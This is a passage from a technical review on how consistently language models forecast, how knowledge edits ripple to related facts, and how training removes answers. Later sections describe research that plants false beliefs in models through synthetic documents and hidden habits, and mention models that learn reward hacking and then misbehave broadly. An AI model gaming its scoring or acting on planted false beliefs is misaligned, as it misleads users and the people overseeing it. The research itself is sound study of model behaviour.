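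A strong favourite makes the check almost useless. Suppose A has a 99% chance of winning and B has 0.6%. B's chance if A loses should be 60%, but the forecaster could answer anything from 0% to 100% and still pass, because the conditional bet will almost certainly be cancelled. A tester could compare the answer directly with 60%, but that figure is unreliable because it is scaled up from such small probabilities.

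Paleka and colleagues use a second measure, based on chance. They imagine a forecaster that runs a perfect simulation of the world 400 times and reports how often each event happens. Its figures would be slightly inconsistent, just as 400 coin tosses rarely give exactly 200 heads. A real forecaster fails if its figures are inconsistent by more than 2.58 standard deviations of that random error. The inconsistency is about 3.6 standard deviations in the example with 50%, 40% and 30%, which both measures detect. It is less than one in the equal split, which both fail to detect.

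### What models did in 2024

Paleka and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, o1-mini and o1-preview, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and three sizes of Meta's Llama 3.1, all current in 2024. Most forecast both with and without written reasoning. Counting two versions of GPT-4o, this made 15 forecasters.

The researchers took 242 questions from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold, all settled between May and August 2024. They also used a language model to write questions from news articles, and took 1,000 whose answers became known in July and August. News articles mostly report things that happened, so the answer to questions based on them tends to be "yes". To reduce this bias, the researchers also had the model write variants about other people or places.

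GPT-4o then combined the questions into related sets. A model scored possible pairs for relevance, to avoid combining unrelated questions such as SpaceX's value and Sri Lanka's rice harvest, and a second model call rejected sets with faulty logic. Each forecaster answered 500 sets for each of the ten checks, one question at a time, except o1-preview, which answered only 50 because it was expensive.

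These are the results for five of the checks, using the arbitrage measure. CONDCOND is COND with a chain of three events instead of two, and PARAPHRASE compares two wordings of one question. The correlations are between a forecaster's average inconsistency and its Brier score, so a positive figure means that more consistent forecasters tended to be more accurate.

| Check | o1-mini failures, forecasting sites | o1-mini failures, news | Correlation, forecasting sites | Correlation, news |
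|---|---|---|---|---|
| COND | 41% | 66% | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| CONDCOND | 30% | 54% | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| EXPEVIDENCE | 47% | 45% | 0.20 | −0.11 |
| NEGATION | 58% | 52% | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| PARAPHRASE | 56% | 53% | 0.57 | 0.13 |

OpenAI's o1-mini, one of the best reasoning models of its time, failed about half of these checks, many by a large margin. On the news questions, the average profit on COND was 0.07, about five times the profit in the worked example. But o1-mini failed NEGATION about as often, so its failures on COND don't necessarily mean that conditional questions were especially hard for it.

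The correlation of 0.92 is striking because a COND score can be computed without knowing how any question turned out. The EXPEVIDENCE check also uses conditional forecasts, but its correlations were close to zero. That result counts against the general conclusion by Paleka and colleagues that checks on conditional probability are the best guide to accuracy. This matters for eliminations, which are a special case of both checks.

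One likely reason for the difference is how the checks treat a forecaster that hedges. As Paleka and colleagues point out, a forecaster that answers 50% to everything passes NEGATION, PARAPHRASE and EXPEVIDENCE. It fails COND badly, because 50% of 50% is 25%, not 50%, and the guaranteed profit is about 0.07. So COND penalizes forecasters that stay close to 50%, which usually also have poor Brier scores. The elimination check would penalize them in the same way.

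Paleka and colleagues warn that they tested few forecasters and that the pattern may not hold for later ones. Several of the 15 were the same model with and without written reasoning, and the analysis left out any that did worse than guessing. With so few forecasters, a correlation of −0.36 could easily be chance. COND's correlation of 0.92 is too high to be easily explained by chance, but COND stands out partly because the researchers could pick the best of ten checks after seeing the results. COND also did well on the news questions, which supports the finding, although the forecasters were the same.

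They also acknowledge that better models may simply be both more consistent and more accurate. For comparison, they correlated the models' error rates on college-level questions from MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, with their Brier scores. The correlation was 0.55 on the questions from forecasting sites and 0.38 on the news questions. COND had a higher correlation on both, so it seems to measure something more specific than exam performance, but it could still reflect general ability that MMLU doesn't capture.

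Paleka and colleagues wrote another 900 questions that nobody can score yet but that will be settled by 2028, and built 3,000 checks from them.

### Repairing one check and breaking another

If consistent forecasters are more accurate, making a forecaster consistent might improve its accuracy. Paleka and colleagues tried this with a program called ArbitrageForecaster. When someone asks it a question, it writes related questions and asks an ordinary model both the original and the related ones. It then works out the prices that an arbitrage trader would choose and returns the new price for the original question.

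ArbitrageForecaster doesn't guarantee consistency even on the check it uses. Suppose a model gives 50%, 60% and 70% to three successive rewordings of a question. ArbitrageForecaster combines the first forecast with the second to get about 55%, and the second with the third to get about 65%, so its answers to the first two wordings are still ten points apart. Running the program on its own output can shrink such gaps.

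The researchers applied it to GPT-4o-mini, one check at a time, for up to four rounds. These are the results on the news questions after the fourth round:

| Check used for the repair | Failures on that check | Failures on COND | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 88% | 0.185 |
| NEGATION | 43% to 9% | 96% | 0.201 |
| PARAPHRASE | 27% to 3% | 95% | 0.175 |
| EXPEVIDENCE | 27% to 20% | 87% | 0.173 |

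Each repair improved results on the check it used. But after the NEGATION repair, GPT-4o-mini failed COND more often, the average profit on COND rose from 0.062 to 0.131, and the forecasts became less accurate.

For example, suppose a model gives P 50%, Q given P 40%, and both together 20%, which satisfies COND. But it also gives "not both" 60%, when it should give 80%. To fix this inconsistency, ArbitrageForecaster raises the forecast for both together to about 29%. It leaves the forecasts for P and for Q given P unchanged, so the set now fails COND.

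The trader's profit is guaranteed across the whole set of forecasts, but ArbitrageForecaster returns only one of them, and that one can become less accurate. In the election example, the trader lowered B's chance of winning from 30% to 25%. If B wins, the new forecast for B is worse than the old one, and only the improvements in the other two forecasts make up for it.

The repair with EXPEVIDENCE went better, nearly halving the average profit over all ten checks, from 0.030 to 0.017, and slightly improving the Brier score. Paleka and colleagues don't regard this as clear evidence, because some of the gain could come from combining several forecasts, which tends to reduce random error whatever rule is used. They couldn't afford to test all the checks together. One round takes 49 model calls per question, and four nested rounds would take millions, at an estimated cost of about $2,500 per question.

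Training for accuracy may be a better way to get consistency. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026), a paper on testing models without outcomes, reports that Chandak and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to reward models for accurate forecasts, and that this reduced the arbitrage profits on Paleka and colleagues' benchmark.

Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, returned to repairing existing forecasts and improved both their consistency and their accuracy. OpenAI's GPT-5.1, with web search, made the forecasts. For each question, another model wrote the opposite question, alternatives that completed a partition of the possible outcomes, and stricter and looser versions. GPT-5.1 answered each of these separately. The total of its probabilities was typically off from 100% by about 47 points for a partition and about 22 points for an event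 and its opposite.

Yuan and colleagues object to repairing inconsistent forecasts using only the numbers. Suppose a forecaster gives a candidate a 40% chance of winning by at least one point and a 50% chance of winning by at least five, even though the second outcome can't be more likely than the first. The nearest coherent figures are 45% for both. If the true probabilities are 40% and 30%, this repair brings the two forecasts closer to the truth overall, but someone who asked only the first question gets a wrong answer in place of a correct one.

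Their alternative uses the forecaster's reasons. They trained a smaller model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, to read all the related questions with their forecasts and the reasoning behind them, and to give a new probability for each. The training rewarded accuracy, consistency and staying close to the original forecasts in about equal measure. They then compared several methods on 1,587 questions published between May and July 2026:

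| Method | Change in Brier score | Change in partition errors |
|---|---|---|
| Trained model that reads the reasoning | −9.3% | −86% |
| Average of ten runs of the forecaster | −6.6% | −42% |
| Nearest coherent figures | −2.8% | −100% |
| Language model without the training | +4.0% | −100% |

The partition errors here include those for an event and its opposite. The untrained model removed every inconsistency but made the forecasts less accurate, so consistency alone was not enough to improve accuracy. When Yuan and colleagues hid the reasoning from the trained model, its improvement in Brier score fell from 9.3% to 2.7%. This suggests that most of the gain came from weighing the arguments behind the forecasts. More than half of the gain may not depend on consistency, since averaging ten runs improved the score by 6.6%.

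The study has no conditional questions, so its evidence about eliminations is indirect.

### Betting against fifteen models

In the largest audit of newer models, *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) collected 365,100 stock price forecasts from 15 models, including Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.5 Flash. A *Dutch book* is a set of bets that wins whatever happens.

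Andrews and Sarkar chose 100 combinations of a stock and a date from late 2025. The model was given the stock's daily returns over the previous 60 trading days, but not its name, and had to forecast the next day's return. They divided the possible returns into four ranges: a fall of more than one standard deviation, a smaller fall, a rise of less than one standard deviation, and a larger rise. Four ranges can be combined into 14 events, such as "a smaller fall or a smaller rise", leaving out the impossible event and the certain one. The model gave a probability for each event in a separate session.

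Their measure of incoherence differs from the one Paleka and colleagues used. Prices stay fixed, but the bettor can stake only one dollar in total. The guaranteed profit then equals the smallest distance d such that moving every forecast by at most d can make the set coherent. In one case, a model gave 40% to a smaller fall, 38.33% to a smaller rise, and 81.67% to one or the other. The last figure should have been 78.33%, the sum of the first two. Spreading the gap of about 3.3 points over the three forecasts moves each by 1.1 points, so the guaranteed profit is 1.1 cents per dollar.

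The most coherent model was GPT-OSS-120B, an open model that OpenAI released in August 2025. A bettor could make an average of 0.2 cents per dollar against it, and at least one cent on 6 of the 100 stock-days. The least coherent was Mistral Small 3.2, against which a bettor could make 20 cents per dollar. Accuracy varied far less, with Brier scores from 0.197 to 0.216.

The more coherent models were also more accurate, with a rank correlation of 0.91. Part of this correlation follows from how coherence and accuracy are measured. Replacing Mistral Small 3.2's forecasts with the nearest coherent ones would have lowered its Brier score by at least 0.003, whatever the stocks did, and the best and worst models' scores differed by only 0.019. Some of the models may also have seen the actual returns in training, which would affect their accuracy.

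FutureSearch, which builds forecasting systems, likewise found that more consistent agents forecast better. It argues that forecasts can be consistent and wrong only if they describe a coherent world that isn't ours, which is hard to do by accident when each forecast is reasonable on its own. This is plausible for unadjusted forecasts, but it doesn't apply to forecasts that a program has made consistent afterwards, as the untrained model in Yuan and colleagues' comparison shows.

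Andrews and Sarkar used GPT-OSS-120B to find out what makes incoherence better or worse:

- Asking about all 14 events in one prompt almost eliminated it, and asking about an event and its opposite together reduced it.
- Averaging five answers to each question helped only a little, because 95% of the answers were the same every time.
- Telling the model to count past returns in each range and start from those proportions made it much worse, although giving the model the counts made it slightly better.
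- Adding a relevant news headline made it worse.
- Adding an irrelevant note often made it worse, in some cases by about ten times. The notes included a remark that the user had drunk coffee that morning and another that the user's phone battery was at 70%.

The repeated answers show that this model's incoherence isn't mainly random. Asking each question many times will measure the incoherence more precisely but won't remove it. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave less steady answers in Kotawala's control experiment.

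Since irrelevant notes can change a forecast, the words "if A doesn't win" might change the forecast for B just by being there. A tester can measure this effect by adding a condition that shouldn't matter, such as rain in Oslo a month after the vote. If B is at 30% without the condition, it should still be at 30% with it. If the forecast rises to 36%, a similar amount of any change after "if A doesn't win" may have nothing to do with A.

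Incoherence also grew when the forecasts had more logical connections. Andrews and Sarkar compared sets of eight forecasts about two stocks, each with four forecasts about single events and four about combinations of events. In some sets, the four combinations together made up one of the single events, so their probabilities had to add up to its probability. The guaranteed profit was about 0.1 cents per dollar higher for those sets than for the others, and 0.2 cents higher in a similar test with two days instead of two stocks. These differences are small but clearly larger than chance would produce. An elimination check adds a connection of this kind, so a model that looks coherent on simple sums may look less coherent on eliminations.

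In one part of the study, the researchers asked about a single day's return two, five or ten years ahead, on the condition that the company would still be listed. The average profit was 0.7 to 0.8 cents per dollar, three to four times as much as for the next day. But the condition was the same in every question, so these questions don't test whether a forecast changes correctly when someone adds a condition.

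Filbry and colleagues list several similar recent audits by other researchers, including Li and Sreedhar's *Outcome-free arbitrage audits and coherence repairs for LLM forecasters*, from a 2026 workshop on AI forecasting.

Andrews and Sarkar's set of questions already contains almost everything needed for an elimination check. It includes questions about the probability that a stock's return is not a smaller fall and the probability that it is a smaller rise. A tester would only have to add "If the return is not a smaller fall, how likely is a smaller rise?" The return must be in exactly one of four ranges. There are 12 such questions for each stock, because any of the four ranges can be excluded, leaving three to ask about. The tester would learn within a day which forecasts were accurate.

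However, the ranges would need more uneven probabilities. If returns followed a bell curve, the four ranges would have probabilities of about 16%, 34%, 34% and 16%. Ruling out a smaller fall would then raise the probability of a smaller rise to 52% under the proportional rule and 46% under an equal split, and a model's other inconsistencies could easily hide a difference that small.

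## What else changes when a stored fact is replaced

Knowledge editing is meant to replace a fact the model stores, usually by changing its weights, whereas a conditional question leaves the model unchanged. Researchers write the fact as a triple of a subject, a relation and an object, such as (Lionel Messi, plays for, Paris Saint-Germain). The edit keeps the subject and relation and replaces the object, here with Inter Miami.

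A footballer plays for one club at a time, so the clubs form a partition, and making Inter Miami the right answer for Messi rules out Paris Saint-Germain. The edit also gives Inter Miami nearly all of the freed probability. How it should affect other questions that depend on the club, such as whether Messi lives in the United States, is less obvious. As in the EXPEVIDENCE check, a coherent model would average its answers over the clubs, weighting each answer by the club's probability.

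A *ripple effect* is a change in other facts that should follow from an edit to one fact. Suppose 95% of Miami's players and 1% of Paris's players live in the United States. If a model assigns a 99% probability to a player being at Paris and 1% to him being at Miami, it should assign about 2% to him living in the United States. If an edit swaps the two clubs' probabilities, that figure should rise to 94%.

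### Six tests of a ripple

Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, introduced a benchmark called RippleEdits. It has six criteria, which they illustrate by giving the musician Prince an invented sibling, Nicholas Carminowe:

| Criterion | What it tests | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Logical generalization | Facts that follow by a rule | Prince is now Carminowe's sibling too |
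| Compositionality I | Facts reached through the new object | Carminowe's profession is now a profession of one of Prince's siblings |
| Compositionality II | Facts about another subject that lead to the edited one | The founder of Paisley Park Records (Prince) has Carminowe as a sibling |
| Subject aliasing | Other names for the subject | Prince Roger Nelson has Carminowe as a sibling |
| Preservation | Other correct objects of the same relation | Tyka Nelson is still Prince's sibling |
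| Relation specificity | Unrelated facts about the subject | Prince's mother is the same person as before |

Adding a sibling doesn't rule out any others, because a person can have several. Half of the benchmark's edits are recent facts of many kinds, which Cohen and colleagues mostly treat as additions to what an older model knows. The other half give a real subject a false object, such as making London the capital of France, and these usually rule out the old answer. A score on the whole benchmark therefore only partly measures how a model handles elimination.

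The facts come from Wikidata, a public database of triples. Of these, 2,000 are recent, 1,000 are about randomly chosen subjects, and 1,000 are about popular subjects. Each edit has about 19 to 27 test questions. Cohen and colleagues counted only edits that worked and questions for which the model already knew the relevant facts before the edit. So a model that failed had the facts it needed but didn't combine them.

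They tested three editors that change weights. MEND trains a second network to turn an ordinary training update into a more local one. ROME makes a small change to a middle layer where it locates the fact, and MEMIT extends ROME to many facts at once. They ran the editors on GPT-2 XL, GPT-J, LLaMA and GPT-NeoX, which have from 1.5 billion to 20 billion weights.

Average scores for the three editors ranged from 38% to 66%. Almost all of them did well with aliases, which raises the averages. On GPT-2, ROME often failed to update facts that should have changed with the edit, getting 26.5% of the logical generalization questions right and about 38% on each kind of compositionality. It also often changed facts that should have stayed the same, scoring only 38% on relation specificity, where the right answer was the one the model had given before the edit.

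With ROME on GPT-J, accuracy on logical generalization was 5.5% for popular subjects and 53.8% for random ones. Cohen and colleagues suggest the gap arises because more facts depend on an edit to a popular subject.

The best results came from putting the new fact in the prompt, after the words "Imagine that", without changing the weights. This beat ROME by more than 10 points on GPT-NeoX and 29 points on LLaMA. With GPT-3, a much larger model, the average was between 78% and 90%, depending on the set of facts. One likely reason is that a model can combine a fact in its prompt with whatever else the question brings up, whereas a change to the weights must already have affected the other fact. However, "imagine that" also asks the model to suppose that things had been different, so the two methods don't test quite the same thing.

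Cohen and colleagues also examined the answers in 200 failures for each combination of model and method. After ROME edits, LLaMA gave the old answer in 20.5% of failures, a response like "unknown" in 45%, and a wrong or irrelevant answer in the other 34.5%. When the new fact was in the prompt instead, it gave a response like "unknown" in 71%. These figures roughly indicate where probability goes when the old answer loses it and the right one doesn't gain it, but the sample seems to mix facts that should change with facts that shouldn't. Keeping the old answer is a failure only when the fact should have changed, so LLaMA probably kept the old answer in more than 20.5% of the failures on those facts after ROME edits.

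### Why some facts follow an edit

Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?*, looked for an explanation in the weights. An answer's *gradient* lists how much a tiny increase in each weight would change that answer's probability. If the gradients for two facts point in similar directions, a weight change that makes one fact more probable tends to make the other more probable too.

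For a small step of size ε along the gradient of fact x, the change in the probability of fact y is approximately

ε × (gradient of x · gradient of y).

The dot product multiplies the two gradients weight by weight and adds up the results. Qin and colleagues divide it by the lengths of both gradients to get a cosine similarity, which they call GradSim. It is 1 if the gradients point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they point in opposite directions. The calculation doesn't depend on whether either fact implies the other, so two logically unrelated facts can change together because the model uses the same weights for both.

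On RippleEdits, GradSim correlated at up to 0.85 with how well edits spread to facts that should change. Some of that correlation may come from edits that failed outright, since the results fell into two clusters that Qin and colleagues attribute to successful and unsuccessful edits. They also acknowledge they haven't shown that similar gradients cause edits to spread.

In the researchers' examples, an edit makes the actor Leonardo DiCaprio a citizen of Syria. When asked what language DiCaprio speaks, an edited model may answer "Syria" instead of "Arabic". The gradient for the edited fact is closer to the gradient for this wrong answer than to that for the right one. When the researchers edited a bilingual model in one language and questioned it in the other, the gradients were nearly perpendicular and the edit rarely carried over.

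In the third example, the most relevant to eliminations, edited versions of GPT-2 XL and LLaMA-2 still continued "Leonardo DiCaprio is not a citizen of" with "Syria". The similarity here was very high, although the paper's summary links its failures to low similarity. The edit had raised the probability of "Syria" almost in step after the statement and after its negation. Training a model on sentences that deny an answer, in order to rule it out, might therefore make that answer more likely.

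GradSim is less useful for predicting damage to unrelated facts. Baser, Yildiz and colleagues (2026), in *CLaRE-ty Amid Chaos*, tested it on 1,000 pairs, each with an edited fact and a fact the edit shouldn't affect, using five editing methods and three models. Its rank correlation with the size of the unwanted change was between 0.31 and 0.69. Their own measure, CLaRE, which compares the model's internal activity in a single layer as it processes the two facts, had correlations between 0.70 and 0.92. They chose the pairs to cover a wide range of changes, which tends to raise the correlations for both measures.

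Baser and colleagues measured only the size of a change, so halving an answer's probability counts the same as doubling it. CLaRE can help someone editing a model choose which facts to check afterwards, but it can't predict which of several competing answers will become more likely.

### A world with exact probabilities

RippleEdits marks each answer as right or wrong. Hase and colleagues wanted to compare an edited model's probabilities with the correct ones. This is rarely possible for real facts because an edit can leave many possible worlds open, so they built an artificial world in which they controlled how facts depend on one another.

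Hase and colleagues took subjects and facts from Wikidata, chose ten relations and linked them in five pairs so that, for example, where people studied affects their occupation and where they were born affects their citizenship. A program then wrote 204 million tokens of simple sentences covering 100,000 facts. They made the text deliberately unreliable by letting up to four of the ten basic sentences for each fact name something other than its main object. They trained a transformer with 83 million weights on this text, and it learned more than 90% of the facts.

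A separate Bayesian model supplied the target probabilities. For a fact such as where someone studied, it counts the sentences that name each school and adds one to every count, so no school starts at zero. A school's probability is its count divided by the total. For an occupation, the model averages over the possible schools, as with Messi's clubs. The model treats an edit as adding enough sentences naming the new school to raise that school's probability to 95%.

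The researchers wrote 5,000 test cases. They edited the transformer with LoRA, a common method that trains a small addition to the weights, and limited the addition to the simplest possible form, known as rank one. These are the results for the edits that should have changed the most likely answer to a dependent question:

| Question | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Error before | Error after |
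|---|---|---|---|---|
| The edited fact | 90% | 100% | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| The dependent fact | 97% | 1% | 0.34 | 0.59 |
| The edited relation, for someone else | 91% | 90% | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| The dependent relation, for someone else | 98% | 98% | 0.34 | 0.34 |

Accuracy is how often the transformer's answer matches the Bayesian model's most probable answer, and error is the average gap between their probabilities. One edit changed Grace Stone Coates's university to San Salvador University, which should have changed her most likely occupation from Hollywood producer to politician. The transformer learned the new university but did not adjust its probabilities for her occupation to match.

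Accuracy probably dropped from 97% to 1% because the transformer kept giving its old answers after the right ones changed, not because the edit destroyed its knowledge of occupations. The table includes only cases in which the right answer changed, so a transformer that was right 97% of the time before the edit and never changed its dependent answers would score at most 3% afterwards. Across all edits, including those that should not have changed the dependent answer, accuracy fell only from 93% to 76%, as expected if the answer should have changed in about 18% of cases and the transformer almost never changed it.

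The error of 0.34 before the edit is also large. The transformer nearly always picked the right occupation but gave it a probability far from the Bayesian one, an error that a test of only the top answer would have missed.

The edits didn't carry over to other ways of stating the same facts either. The transformer's probability for an object should equal its probability that the full sentence "is true". The average gap between these probabilities grew from 0.38 to 0.53 after the edits. An edited model could complete a sentence with the new university and still not classify that sentence as true.

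This experiment has several limits. The transformer was tiny, and Hase and colleagues expect that a larger one might do better. They used only one editing method, although other researchers have found it competitive with specialized ones. The target probabilities also rely on a list of dependencies that the researchers gave the Bayesian model, while the transformer had to infer them from the text.

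Given that list, the Bayesian model assigns the same occupation probabilities to everyone who attended the same school, whatever the text says about them individually. But the transformer had seen at least six sentences calling Coates a Hollywood producer. A person who had read those sentences and then heard about a different university might reasonably still think Coates was a producer. So part of the final error of 0.59 may reflect a different assumption about the world rather than a failure to update.

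Conditioning and imaging give the same targets here, as they did for the fire alarm and the evacuation, because the edit changes a cause (a person's education) and the test is about its effect.

### The answers that are neither old nor new

A replacement gives nearly all the probability to one new answer, but the others still share what is left. Suppose seven of the ten sentences about someone's education name school X, three name school Y and none name school Z. Adding one to each count gives 8, 4 and 1 (ignoring all other schools). To raise Z to 95%, an edit must add 227 sentences that name it. The counts are then 8, 4 and 228, which gives X 3.3% and Y 1.7%.

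After the edit, X is still twice as likely as Y, because the Bayesian model treats the edit as strong evidence for Z and shrinks all the other probabilities by the same factor. If someone had instead learned that X was wrong, X's probability should have fallen to zero, and Y and Z would have kept their old ratio of 4 to 1.

The published averages don't show whether the transformer kept X and Y at two to one, because they measure how far its probabilities were from the Bayesian ones, not how it divided the remaining probability. RippleEdits doesn't show this either, because it checks whether the right name appears in up to 20 tokens of output, and a model that gives the new answer 60% probability may pass just as easily as one that gives it 99%. Both studies provide direct evidence that edits often fail to spread to dependent facts, but at most indirect evidence of how the surviving answers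 share the probability.

The artificial world could be adapted to measure those shares. Its text already contains negated sentences, so a tester could edit the transformer with a sentence that denies X and gives no other answer, then compare its probabilities for Y and Z with the Bayesian ones. But about 80% of the facts have only two possible objects in the training text, the main one and a randomly chosen distractor. Ruling out X for these facts leaves only one familiar alternative, so there is no ratio to preserve. The tester would have to use the other 20% or write a new text with at least three objects for each fact.

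The transformer would also need to handle "not" better. Even before any edit, the sum of its probabilities for a sentence and the sentence's negation differed from 100% by an average of 22 points. Unless this improves, the test could fail because the model mishandled the denial, and that failure wouldn't show how it redistributes probability.

### Editors that plan for ripples

Newer editors try to control in advance how an edit affects related facts. In *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) first measured these effects with five existing editors on GPT-J. On average, 62.5% of the facts that should have changed did, but so did 64.7% of the facts that should have stayed the same. These two problems are hard to solve separately because the same change to the weights produces both.

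Their own method, JNO, first lists which related facts should change and which shouldn't. It then chooses the internal targets for the edit and its consequences together. It keeps the targets of closely linked facts from moving too far apart and limits the changes most likely to alter facts that should stay the same. If the planned targets don't produce the intended answers well enough, JNO doesn't make the edit.

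In a test of JNO on 839 edits to LLaMA3, a model with eight billion weights, the edited fact came out right 96.2% of the time. JNO scored 58%, 72% and 73% on three measures of whether related facts changed as they should, compared with 49%, 63% and 69% for the best earlier method on each. It also preserved more of the facts that shouldn't change, scoring 72% and 64% on two measures, up from 59% and 50%.

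This is clear progress, but JNO uses a set of logical rules to generate related facts with their new answers, rather than relying on the model to infer them. The editor then writes those facts into the weights along with the main edit. Huang and colleagues gave the same related facts to the older methods, so the comparison is fair. Even with that help, more than a quarter of the related facts came out wrong by every measure. And when an edit rules out an answer without replacing it, nobody can list the related facts and their new answers until they have decided how probable each remaining answer should be.

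### Facts taught through documents

Another approach, *synthetic document finetuning*, trains a model on thousands of invented articles, textbook passages and other texts that treat a false claim as true. In *Believe It or Not* (2025), Slocum, Minder and colleagues compared it with prompting and with AlphaEdit, an editor from the same family as ROME. One false claim they tested was that cakes bake best at 450°F rather than 350°F.

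Researchers tested whether the model would use the claim in tasks that didn't mention it, such as writing code for a smart oven or estimating a bakery's maintenance budget. They also challenged the model to defend the claim. AlphaEdit did poorly on both kinds of test. Prompting worked well on the indirect tasks, but models often gave up the claim when challenged. Models trained on the documents used the claim widely and usually defended it, except when it contradicted something as basic as the law of gravity.

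This is an imperfect test of ripple effects, because a model could have read about a consequence instead of inferring it. The documents came from a long description of a world in which the claim was true, and that description included some of the claim's implications. Slocum and colleagues included them on purpose, because a bare claim leaves too much open. For example, the claim that gravity weakens with the cube of distance doesn't settle whether a year on Earth would be a different length or something else would keep it the same.

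They also used probes to check whether the old answer had been ruled out. A *probe* is a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity, here to predict whether the model represents a statement as true or false. After the models were trained on the documents, the probes usually classified the new claim as true and the original fact as false. The probes gave the same result when models were prompted instead, even though those models often abandoned the claim when challenged. A probe's result therefore isn't enough to establish that the old answer is permanently gone.

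The probes compared only the old and new answers, so for cakes they left out 325°F, 375°F and 425°F. A model that has learned to answer 450°F might now give 425°F a higher probability than 325°F, because 425°F is closer to the new answer, or it might keep the old ratio between them. The claim that 450°F is best doesn't determine which of these is right, but a tester could at least measure the probability of every answer before and after the training.

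Training on documents normally requires a separate run for every fact. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, trained one model to accept any fact placed between special tags in its prompt. They gave it documents about thousands of false facts, each preceded by the fact in the tags, and then tested it on facts it hadn't seen. They counted a test as successful only if the model acted on the fact without mentioning where it came from.

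On simple questions, the success rate rose from 9% for the original model to 65% after training on 100 facts and 86% after 10,000. The model also worked out some consequences of the tagged facts. In one test, the tags placed New York City in the Himalayas and made it the capital of Canada, and the model had to estimate how high above sea level Canada's capital was. On questions like this, it did nearly as well as models trained on a single fact, except on questions about events after its original training.

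The model did worse when a user brought back the old, true answer. It dropped the false fact more often than models trained on that fact alone if the question assumed the true answer or the user insisted twice that reliable sources disagreed. A model can therefore reason from a new answer without firmly excluding the old one, and testing only the new answer's consequences would miss this.

Training on documents can also change beliefs that have no logical connection to them. In *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto*, Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents that mentioned invented companies and people, to give the models certain hidden habits. Afterwards, the models were more likely to treat other fictional things as real, a change they call *reality drift*. Qwen3-14B's probability that Harry Potter is real rose from 1% to 55%, and its probability for the Tyrell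 Corporation, from the film *Blade Runner*, rose from 3% to 53%.

These figures come from the model's token probabilities for "real" and "fictional", rescaled to total 100%. They don't necessarily mean the model would tell a user that Harry Potter exists. But "real" and "fictional" form a partition, and the documents moved half the probability from one to the other although they contained no evidence about Harry Potter. No rule for sharing out freed probability would produce that result.

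The drift was smaller when Nutter and colleagues trained a version of the model from before it became an assistant, then added the resulting weight changes to the finished assistant. They call this grafting. It left Harry Potter at 25% and the Tyrell Corporation at 18%. In a separate test with five false claims, grafting avoided 73% of the drift on made-up names but installed the claims somewhat less strongly, scoring 82 out of 100 against 93 for ordinary training. Putting a fixed marker at the start of every training document also reduced the drift, but it weakened the behaviour the documents were meant to teach.

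Adding an association seems to be easier than replacing one. Earlier work had found that models that learn to reward-hack, which means exploiting flaws in how a task is scored, can start to misbehave in unrelated ways. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) tried to break that link by training models on documents that presented reward hacking as acceptable. The models described reward hacking more favourably, but they still misbehaved widely after further training taught them to reward-hack. Jose and Stastny conclude that synthetic documents can predictably steer what a model learns later when they add a new association, but do not reliably override an existing one, and that trying to override one has unpredictable effects.

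## Training an answer away without supplying another

An edit that moves Messi to Inter Miami specifies where the freed probability should go. Other kinds of training only forbid an answer. In *machine unlearning*, developers try to remove private, copyrighted or dangerous information from a model, often by training it to give certain answers less often. Reinforcement learning can similarly penalize a wrong solution to a mathematics problem. Neither method names a replacement, so both resemble A's alibi more than an edit does. But where the probability goes then depends largely on the arithmetic of training, which contains no information about which remaining answer is correct.

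### Lowering one score

A language model first computes a score for every possible next token. A function called *softmax* then turns the scores into probabilities:

p(B) = exp(score of B) / sum of exp(score) over all the options.

The sum is the same for B and C, so it cancels when one probability is divided by the other:

p(B) / p(C) = exp(score of B − score of C).

A's score doesn't appear in this ratio. If someone could lower only A's score, B and C would stay at 3:2, and with A's score low enough they would end at 60% and 40%. So softmax by itself follows the proportional rule. *When Does In-Context Search Help?* (2026) uses the same fact in a proof where raising one option's score multiplies the probability of every other option by the same factor.

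### One step of training

Training rarely changes one score alone. *Gradient descent* adjusts everything it can in whatever direction reduces a chosen quantity fastest, and to train against A, the simplest choice is log p(A). Suppose for now that the three scores can move freely. Raising B's score is another way to make A less likely, so a step of size s changes all three:

- A's score falls by s × (1 − p(A)).
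- B's score rises by s × p(B).
- C's score rises by s × p(C).

To keep their old ratio, B and C would need the same increase in score. B gets more because it was already more probable. With probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20% and a step of 1, A's score falls by 0.5, B's rises by 0.3 and C's by 0.2. The difference of 0.1 multiplies the ratio of B to C by exp(0.1), or about 1.105. Further steps widen the gap:

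| Steps against A | A | B | C | B divided by C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 30% | 20% | 1.50 |
| 1 | 32% | 43% | 26% | 1.66 |
| 2 | 14% | 57% | 29% | 1.96 |
| 3 | 4% | 69% | 27% | 2.59 |
| 5 | 0.2% | 88% | 12% | 7.18 |

After one step, the result is close to that of the proportional rule, which would put B at 41% when A is at 32%. After five steps, B has nearly all the probability, and C has less than it had before training. Most of this distortion happens after A's probability is already close to zero. The logarithm of that probability keeps falling as A approaches zero, so the updates to the scores don't shrink.

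The effect depends on which suspect the training penalizes. Two steps against C, the least likely, give A 72%, B 26% and C 2%. B has fallen from 30%, even though one of its two rivals is nearly ruled out. For a small step, a surviving answer gains only if its probability plus that of the penalized answer exceeds the sum of the squares of all the probabilities. That sum is close to one when a single answer dominates, so penalizing an unlikely answer then lowers every other answer except the dominant one.

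### The squeezing effect

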